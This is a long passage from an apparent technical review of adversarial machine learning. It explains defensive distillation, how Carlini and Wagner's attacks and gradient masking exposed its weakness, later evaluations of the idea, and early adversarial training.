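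Hinton and colleagues also illustrated how much information soft labels can carry by removing every 3 from the images used to train the small network. The network still classified most of the test 3s correctly, and 98.6% of them after the researchers adjusted a single offset in its last layer. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

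### The same procedure without the shrinking

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used distillation without compressing the network. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with its softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
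3. Train another network of exactly the same shape, the distilled network, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the distilled network's temperature to 1 and use it.

Training a network to copy another of the same size may seem pointless, as Goodfellow and Papernot concede in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017). The case for it rests on the difference between the two kinds of label. With an ordinary label the loss is $-\log p_y$, which rewards the network for pushing the correct class to 1 and every other class to 0. With soft labels $q_i$ from the teacher, the loss becomes

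$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

and every class has its own target. A badly written 7 might have a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues argue that such labels stop the network from becoming overconfident and from fitting its training images too tightly, so that it behaves more sensibly on the images around them.

The loss above is lowest when the distilled network gives exactly the teacher's probabilities, so perfect training would reproduce the teacher and gain nothing. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that real training only approximates the optimum and that the distilled network did better in their tests. They also argue from learning theory that distillation should generalise well, though they say they have not strictly proved it. The case for the defence therefore depended mostly on the experiments.

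### What they required of a defence

Papernot and colleagues required a defence to change the network's architecture little, keep its accuracy on ordinary images, add little to its running time, and work on images fairly close to the training data. Distillation meets the first and third requirements because the finished network has the same architecture as an undefended one and runs at the same speed. Distillation does need one more round of training.

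They ruled out $L_1$ and $L_2$ weight decay because of the accuracy requirement, "as they will cause underfitting". The evidence for underfitting was the few experiments of 2013 and 2014, in which only the heaviest penalties had clearly hurt accuracy. They did not compare distillation with weight decay or any other standard regularisation method.

Papernot and colleagues also rejected training penalties on the input gradient. Such penalties slow training, and they limit a network's sensitivity only to infinitesimal changes, which the group thought too weak a constraint to solve the problem. The second objection is sound, but it applies equally to their own main argument.

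### The Jacobian argument

The Jacobian of a classifier is the table of rates at which each output probability changes as each pixel changes. For MNIST it has 10 × 784 entries. Papernot and colleagues worked out each entry for a softmax at temperature $T$. In a slightly tidied form, with the probabilities $p$ also taken at temperature $T$, it is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T} \Big( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \Big)$$

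They conclude that raising $T$ with the logits fixed shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both because of the factor $1/T$ and because the softmax divides the logits by $T$ before exponentiating them. When the entries are smaller, a small change to the image changes the output less, and the derivatives give less guidance to an attacker who follows them.

This conclusion holds for a network whose probabilities are already spread out, but not for a confident one. In the three-class network above, the probability of class A changes with its logit at a rate of $p_A(1-p_A)/T$. The rate is 0.00005 at $T = 1$, 0.023 at $T = 5$, 0.012 at $T = 20$ and 0.002 at $T = 100$. It rises steeply before it falls because at $T = 1$ the probability is so close to 1 that it can hardly change. Even at $T = 100$ the rate is about 50 times higher than at $T = 1$.

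The larger gap is that the argument concerns a network running at temperature $T$, while the defended network runs at temperature 1, where the factor $1/T$ disappears. Papernot and colleagues suspect that the lower sensitivity "is encoded in the weights during training" and so survives the change, but they say that "further formal analysis is needed". The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, because a network can cancel a temperature of 100 by making its logits 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner later found that distilled networks do roughly that.

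The temperature divides all the logits by the same number, which leaves the largest one largest. A distilled network therefore returns the same class for every image at $T = 100$ as at $T = 1$, and has exactly the same adversarial examples. Only its confidence changes, as it does when every weight of a linear classifier is halved. Distillation could make a network more robust only if training on soft labels moved the boundaries between the classes.

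### The saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, now usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). They had published it shortly before in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible, so its budget is measured in $L_0$. It is a targeted attack, and $t$ stands for the target class.

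The attack starts by computing the Jacobian. For every pair of pixels $(p, q)$ it then adds up two quantities, where $F_j$ is the network's output for class $j$:

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Brightening the pair raises the target class's score if $\alpha$ is positive, and lowers the combined score of the other classes if $\beta$ is negative. Among the pairs that do both, the attack chooses the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and sets both pixels to full brightness. It then removes them from the search, recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and repeats until the network returns $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

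The search uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, a pixel with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ and another with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$ each fail alone, but their sums, $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, qualify. The search is greedy, taking the pair that looks best at each step and never undoing a choice.

Against an undefended MNIST network, the attack reached its target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The limit on changed pixels, 14.29% or 112 pixels, came from a test of human perception on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits with changes up to that limit. When more pixels were changed, they named 71% correctly.

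### The results of 2015

Papernot and colleagues trained two nine-layer convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They drew 100 test images at random from each dataset and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 targets per network. The attack could change at most 112 input values, or 3.6% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. They repeated the test on networks distilled at nine temperatures.

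| Distillation temperature | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MNIST | 95.89% | 91% | 82.23% | 24.67% | 6.78% | 1.34% | 1.44% | 0.45% | 1.45% | 0.45% |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 87.67% | 67% | 47.56% | 18.23% | 13.23% | 9.34% | 6.23% | 5.11% |

On MNIST, a success rate of 0.45% is four successes in 900 attempts, and the results between $T = 20$ and $T = 100$ differ by only a few images.

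Distillation at $T = 1$ gave almost no protection, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than without it. The temperature was therefore probably the source of the effect, but this result does not show what soft labels contribute, because at $T = 1$ a confident teacher's labels are nearly the same as ordinary ones. In their one control on the labels, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on softened labels written by hand, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for each of the others. The attack succeeded 86% of the time, and they concluded that the protection came from the information in the teacher's probabilities. A better control would have been to attack the teacher itself, trained at $T = 100$ on ordinary labels and then run at $T = 1$, but the paper reports no such test. If the attack had failed on that network too, the soft labels would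 not have been the cause.

Distillation lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 points on CIFAR-10, and some distilled networks did slightly better than the original. At $T = 20$, the CIFAR-10 network classified 81.39% of test images correctly, against 80.95% without distillation. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, a small drop that nearly doubled its errors, from 49 to 95.

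Papernot and colleagues also estimated what share of input values an attacker must change on average to cause an error. For MNIST it rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$, and for CIFAR-10 from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$. The MNIST figure after distillation is about 108 pixels, just short of the 112 at which the attack stopped, so most of the searches probably reached that limit. A better search might have needed fewer pixels.

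### Gradients below $10^{-40}$

To confirm the Jacobian argument, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the derivatives that the attack uses for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below $10^{-40}$ for only 8. With distillation at $T = 100$, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908. They describe this as a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{30}$ and take it as evidence that the network had become smoother around its inputs.

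The Jacobian argument cannot account for a reduction of that size, because its explicit factor, $1/T$, is 0.01 at a temperature of 100. The experiments also ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and rounds to zero not far below that, so numbers under $10^{-40}$ reflect the computer's arithmetic more than the shape of the classifier.

Another table in the same paper suggests a different explanation, which is that distillation made the network extremely confident. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence over all images, counting wrong answers as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the network at $T = 20$ classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%. Papernot and colleagues saw the higher confidence as a benefit, but a softmax this close to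 certainty has almost no gradient, whether or not an adversarial example lies nearby.

### The FGSM test of July 2016

The 2015 paper named three attacks that future work should try: the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, FGSM, and genetic algorithms, which improve an image by repeated random variation and selection. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested FGSM on the same MNIST architecture, using all 10,000 test images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of images against the undefended network and fewer than 1.5% against the network distilled at $T = 100$.

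This seemed to be strong support, since FGSM changes every pixel a little and JSMA changes a few pixels a lot. But the idea that distillation works by making gradients smaller does not explain the result well. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it takes the same step whether the entry is $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-33}$. Shrinking the gradient does not affect the attack until the entries become exactly zero, and then the attack leaves the image unchanged. A success rate below 1.5% is close to the error rate without any attack, because a distilled network misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits.

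### Why it persuaded, and what nobody had tried

Defensive distillation had far better results than any earlier defence, and anyone who could train a softmax classifier could apply it by training once more. Papernot and colleagues also gave a theoretical account of the method, which they presented in May 2016 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. It needed no adversarial examples during training, so it did not seem tied to any particular attack. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, still called this its most appealing feature after others had broken the original version. Even Carlini and Wagner, who did much to break it, described it as "one of the only defenses giving strong security guarantees". In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* listed it and adversarial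 training as the only two methods to have provided a significant defence, but warned that more computing power could easily break both.

Until July 2016, this reputation rested on tests of only one attack, in one norm, with success rates measured on just 100 images per dataset. The paper that introduced the attack, JSMA, recommends computing the Jacobian from the logits, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the saliency maps less accurate. But Papernot's team used the softmax outputs when they attacked distilled networks, according to a footnote in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

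They did not try a transfer attack either, although their paper relies on transfer to justify giving the attacker access to the network. They could easily have crafted adversarial examples on the undefended network from the same experiment and tested them on the distilled network, whose tiny gradients could not have stopped such an attack.

Papernot and colleagues also did not try an adaptive attack. They argued that existing attacks are approximately optimal whatever the model, and that it was not clear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could use that knowledge. They concluded that the defence would not start an arms race. But JSMA is a greedy search that cannot undo a bad choice, and FGSM takes a single step, so neither is guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists. An attacker who knew the temperature could also divide the logits by it again before computing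 a gradient.

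## The attacks that broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation appeared in November 2015. In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, published an attack that succeeded against it almost every time. Their most important change was to divide the logits by the temperature again before computing a gradient.

### How a high temperature erases the gradient

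A network trained at $T = 100$ can cancel the temperature by making its logits 100 times larger, and training increases them by nearly that much. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

The defender then sets the temperature to 1 and leaves the logits as they are. Take a network with only two classes, whose logits for some image are 500 apart. The probability of the wrong class is

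$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{500}} \approx e^{-500} \approx 10^{-217}$$

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero. With two classes, the input gradient of the loss is $p\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}})$. If $p$ is zero, so is the gradient at every pixel, however steeply the logits themselves change. (A 64-bit number can hold $10^{-217}$, so the protection owed something to the number format.)

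An attacker who has the network can divide its logits by any number before the softmax.

| Logits divided by | Gap between the logits | Probability of the wrong class | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $10^{-217}$ | zero |
| 5 | 100 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | barely above zero |
| 20 | 25 | $10^{-11}$ | usable |
| 100 | 5 | 0.007 | usable |

Dividing the logits by 100 gives the wrong class a probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and the gradient is no smaller than that of an ordinary network with a gap of 5. The division scales the gradient by 1/100, but the distilled network's logits also respond about 100 times more strongly to changes in pixel values, so the two factors cancel. Because the division never changes the predicted class, an adversarial example found this way also fools the defender's network.

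The same saturation stopped the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, because the search began with a gradient of zero. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by $T$ was enough to make it work again.

### Repairing the saliency-map attack

The July 2016 note by Carlini and Wagner is about three pages long and deals with JSMA, the attack on which the defence had built its reputation. They trained the same architecture on MNIST and changed the attack in three ways. They took derivatives of the probabilities after dividing the logits by $T$, writing $\hat{F}(x)$ for the softmax of $Z(x)/T$, where $Z(x)$ stands for the logits. They changed one pixel at a time instead of a pair. And they ranked pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of $-\alpha\beta$, which for a single pixel $x_p$ and target class $t$ comes to

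$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero and the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

The repaired attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at $T = 100$, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, about a third of the 112 that the original attack allowed. It also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

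The repaired attack did worse against an ordinary network than against a distilled one, succeeding 86% of the time and changing 45 pixels on average. The comparison gives no sign that distillation added security. Carlini and Wagner warn against concluding that it made the network easier to attack, however, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation of why the original attack, JSMA, failed on distilled networks is only partly convincing. It accounts for the version of JSMA that uses derivatives of the softmax outputs, which vanish. JSMA as first published uses derivatives of the logits, which do not vanish, and Carlini and Wagner report that it fails on distilled networks too. They attribute this to JSMA counting changes to all the logits equally. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least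 likely class's logit by 15, even though the network has no chance of choosing that class. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100 and leaves their signs and the ranking of the pixels unchanged. Scale alone can't explain the failure, so the distilled network must have differed from the ordinary one in some other respect.

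FGSM is similarly puzzling. Dividing the logits by $T$ should have made the attack effective again, but Carlini and Wagner report that it did not and that they cannot explain why.

### An attack built as an optimisation problem

The repaired JSMA was still a greedy search. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published three stronger attacks, one for each of the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. The other two build on the $L_2$ attack.

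The attacker wants the shortest change $\delta$ for which the network returns the target class $t$. Gradient descent cannot use that condition directly, since an image either meets it or doesn't, with no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network returns $t$, and minimised

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

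The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change short. The 2013 search had the same form, with the cross-entropy loss as $f$. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions and settled on

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the function stops falling and the search turns to making the change smaller. In most of their tests $\kappa$ is 0, so any lead is enough.

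Using logits made a large difference even on ordinary networks. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the attack always succeeded when $f$ measured the lead in logits, but succeeded 44% of the time when $f$ measured the lead in probabilities. The attack also always succeeded with cross-entropy, but the changes it found were about 25% longer.

Carlini and Wagner trace this to the constant $c$. Probabilities barely change near the original image, then change very quickly near the decision boundary. For losses that depend on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end, and the search overshoots. The target class's logit, by contrast, rises in almost a straight line from the original image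 to the adversarial example.

#### Finding the constant

A one-dimensional example shows what $c$ does and why the size of the logits stops mattering. Suppose the leading class is 10 logits ahead of the target and each unit of $L_2$ length closes the gap by 5, so the shortest successful change has length 2. Minimising $d^2 + c\,(10 - 5d)$ over the length $d$ gives $d = 2.5c$. The search therefore stops halfway, at length 1, when $c = 0.4$, but reaches length 2 and succeeds when $c = 0.8$.

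If every logit is 100 times larger, as is roughly true after distillation, the gap is 1,000 and each unit of length closes 500 of it. The shortest successful change still has length 2, and the search now finds it at $c = 0.008$. Changing $c$ fully compensates for the temperature, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the temperature was.

The attacker looks for the smallest $c$ that yields an adversarial example. On an MNIST network, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and values above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find $c$, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

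#### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can cut off any excess after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Building the cut-off into the objective creates flat spots, in which a pixel that has gone too far has a gradient of zero and never comes back. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They let the search move a new quantity $w_i$ for each pixel and set

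$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, so the pixel's brightness stays between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. The brightness is 0.5 when $w_i = 0$, 0.98 when $w_i = 2$, and 0.02 when $w_i = -2$.

They also ran the search from several random starting points, to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum, and rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file. If the rounded image no longer fooled the network, they repaired it by adjusting single pixels. Their success rates count only images that still fooled the network after this step.

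#### The other two distances

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly, starting with every pixel free to change. After each successful run, it finds the pixel whose change contributes least to success and fixes that pixel at its original value. It stops when the $L_2$ attack fails. JSMA instead starts with no pixels selected and adds them.

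The $L_\infty$ distance depends only on the most altered pixel, so gradient descent tends to reduce the change to one pixel while increasing the change to another. The attack instead penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

### What distillation was worth under the new attacks

All three attacks made distilled networks output the target class in 100% of attempts. The table gives the average size of the input change needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, with distillation at $T = 100$.

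| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the distances from the images to the adversarial examples grew by between an eighth and a quarter, but too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances grew by about 80%. Either distillation moved the CIFAR-10 network's boundaries somewhat further from the images, or the attack was a little worse at finding the nearest point on them. The gain was still too small to count as a defence. The attack's average $L_\infty$ change on the distilled network was 0.023, below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, even though the attacker was aiming at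 a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

They also repeated the 2015 experiment on temperature, training MNIST networks at values from 1 to 100. JSMA's success against these networks fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as the defenders had reported. With the new $L_2$ attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had a correlation of −0.05 with the temperature, which is practically none. The steady improvement in the 2015 table reflected how badly JSMA handled large logits.

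### Attacking through another network

The attacks described so far use the defended network's weights and handle its gradient with some care. An attacker can also avoid using that gradient by making the adversarial examples on another network.

Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ to make adversarial examples that transfer between networks. With $\kappa = 20$, the search continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other by 20, so the source network misclassifies the example with high confidence. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and tested examples made on one against the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about 20. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at $T = 100$, the transfer rate reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$.

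The higher threshold fits the slightly longer distances in the table. A distilled network does seem to need a somewhat larger, and so more visible, change to the input, but an attacker can produce it by changing one setting.

#### Training a substitute from labels alone

Transfer in this form assumes that the attacker has training images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker can only submit images to the target network and see which labels come back. The team included Goodfellow and four of the five inventors of defensive distillation.

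1. The attacker collects a few plausible images, for example ten of each digit, and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels.
3. For each image $x$, the attacker computes how the substitute's output for the label given by the target changes with each pixel. Adding 0.1 times the sign of each of these rates to $x$ gives a new image, in a direction where the substitute's answer is sensitive.
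4. The attacker asks the target to label the new images, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeats.

Each round doubles the set, so six rounds starting from 100 images need 6,400 labels. The substitute only needs boundaries in roughly the same places as the target's, so it does not have to be accurate. In a test on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for its customers, the substitute classified 81% of test digits correctly. Even so, the target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute with a budget of 0.3. When the team started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the target misclassified 78.72%.

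They then used the method to attack MNIST networks that they had distilled themselves, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM computed directly on these networks failed, as the defenders had reported, but FGSM computed on a substitute succeeded at every temperature. The substitute had learned only from labels, which the temperature doesn't affect, and it had trained in the ordinary way, so its gradient was intact. This showed that FGSM-style adversarial examples existed for distilled networks and that an attacker could find them without seeing the weights, though it didn't explain why the direct attack kept failing after the division by $T$.

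### Gradient masking

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, Papernot and colleagues also named this kind of failure gradient masking. They define it as building a model without useful gradients, which makes adversarial examples hard to construct directly but leaves the model vulnerable to examples made on a smoother version of it.

Goodfellow and Papernot explain the idea with a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now produces no change in the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the image. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats.

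At temperature 1, a distilled network outputs little more than a label, because its softmax gives almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Defensive distillation was not intended to hide gradients. OpenAI described gradient masking as something that learning algorithms find fairly easily when people train them to resist attacks without more specific instructions.

The explanation proposed with the substitute attack was that distillation shrinks the gradient only in small neighbourhoods of the training images. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) gives a more exact account. Distillation removes the input gradient at every image the network classifies correctly, whether or not it was in the training set, because it drives the top probability towards 1. Where the network is wrong, distillation makes it more certain of the wrong class.

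If distillation protected networks only by hiding the gradient, an attack that uses no gradient should work equally well on distilled and ordinary networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested this with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted label. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those steps after which the network is still wrong. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack fooled both kinds with changes of similar size.

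### The defenders' reply

In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel conceded that an attacker could evade the original defence with examples from an undefended surrogate model or with optimisation attacks of the Carlini–Wagner type. They attributed the second failure to gradient masking, saying that the defence destroyed the gradients that attacks relied on "instead of reducing the model's error". They then proposed a new version of the defence.

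It keeps the two networks and drops the high temperature, which stays at 1 throughout. What passes from the teacher to the distilled network is a measure of how unsure the teacher is. To obtain it, the defender leaves dropout switched on after training and runs each training image through the teacher $N$ times. Each run gives slightly different logits $z^m$. Their spread around the average $\bar{z}$ is the uncertainty:

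$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \big(z^m_j(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\big)^2$$

The distilled network has one extra class, for outliers. Its label for a training image divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, and the outlier class receives

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}$$

Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty then gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject images like it. To deal with very small changes, they also added a penalty based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one.

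They tested the new version only on MNIST. It classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, against 98.41% for the same network without the defence, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of FGSM examples, 92.2% of JSMA examples and 96.0% of examples from an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. The defended network either recovered the original class or rejected the input for a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an $L_2$ length below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when the attacker set its confidence $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5.

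This evaluation was better than the one in 2015. This time Papernot and McDaniel ran transfer attacks from defended and undefended surrogates, and found that they worked about as well as direct attacks. A defence that only hid its gradient would have done much worse against transfer attacks than against direct ones, so the result is reasonable evidence that the worst of the gradient masking was gone.

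Papernot and McDaniel's evaluation is weaker evidence of robustness, and they call it preliminary. The defence left a gap that the optimisation attack could exploit, and the paper includes no attack designed around the outlier class or the uncertainty labels. The score also counts a rejected image as a success for the defender, which makes it hard to compare with robust accuracy.

### Attempts to revive the claim

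*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) later applied distillation to networks that classify text and found that it had only a minimal effect. It neither made the networks more robust nor stopped adversarial texts from transferring between them.

*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) still reports that distillation defended successfully against 71% of attacks, using a model trained on 100 samples. In its worked example, a medical image labelled as one type of bone fracture fools the original model but not the distilled one. The attack had targeted the original model, so the test shows that some adversarial examples fail to transfer between two networks, but gives little evidence of how well the distilled model resists attacks aimed at it.

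In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at a high temperature on ordinary labels, with no teacher, and ran them at temperature 1. The 2015 paper lacked this control because it never attacked a network trained that way. Xuan, Yang and Li measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

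| Training temperature | No attack | PGD on the cross-entropy loss | Attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Under PGD, the network trained at $T = 100$ loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. The temperature alone can therefore protect a network against gradient attacks, without soft labels.

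The last column shows that little of the apparent robustness is real. The robust accuracy of the network trained at $T = 100$ is at most 37.32%. Even that is probably too high, since the Carlini–Wagner attack in this experiment left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero. Xuan and colleagues argue that running the attacks at temperature 1 is the fair test because it does not weaken the gradients. For a network trained at 100, it does weaken them, as the two-class example shows. Xuan and colleagues do acknowledge that the robustness does not hold against targeted attacks.

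Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, reproduced the effect by changing only a model's confidence. They took a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and divided its logits by a number far below 1, which makes the model extremely confident without changing its answers. They then ran standard attacks that swap words or alter letters. In a further test, the attacker first searched for a temperature that brought the model's confidence back in line with its accuracy on ordinary reviews, then looked for adversarial texts on this recalibrated copy and submitted them to the model without the recalibration.

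| Accuracy under attack | TextFooler (words) | PWWS (words) | DeepWordBug (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Same overconfident model, attacker recalibrates | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |

The model's apparent robustness roughly tripled and then vanished, although its answers stayed the same throughout. Two of these attacks are black-box methods that compare the model's probabilities before and after each swap instead of computing a gradient, but a saturated softmax hides those differences too.

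Raina and colleagues also trained a model at a temperature of 200, again without a teacher, and found that some added robustness remained after the attacker recalibrated it. Its accuracy under the three attacks was 26.8%, 31.5% and 35.2%, compared with 18.8%, 21.4% and 21.1% for the same training at temperature 1, and it lost one percentage point on ordinary reviews. A stronger attack might shrink the gain, since these figures come from a fixed set of attacks. If the gain is real, it matches the modest increase in distances that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10, and it is far short of what the 2015 paper claimed.

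## Training on attacks: from one gradient step to many

Unlike weight decay, dropout and distillation, attack-based training (also called adversarial training) shows the network adversarial examples. It generates attacks against the network while the network is still learning, and trains it to answer correctly on them. The idea dates from the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, but early versions failed in ways that took several years to understand.

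### A pool of examples, then a single step

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on ordinary images mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. They kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone. The gain appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers, with a separate pool for each layer. Their goal was accuracy on ordinary digits, and they report no error rate under attack for this network. Finding each example took a long optimisation, which made larger experiments impractical.

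FGSM removed that obstacle, since it needs only one extra gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to each image and its FGSM version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\, y\big)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recomputed the attack as the weights changed, so the network always trained against its current weaknesses. This training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.78%. But they tested robustness only with FGSM, the attack used in training.

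### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They made half the images in each training batch adversarial, using a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest probability. They tested the network with that attack and with attacks of 20 small steps, all at a budget of 16/255.

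| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, one-step attack training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on one-step attacks protected the network almost completely against one-step attacks but hardly at all against 20-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this did not make the network more robust, and they suspected that they needed a much larger one.

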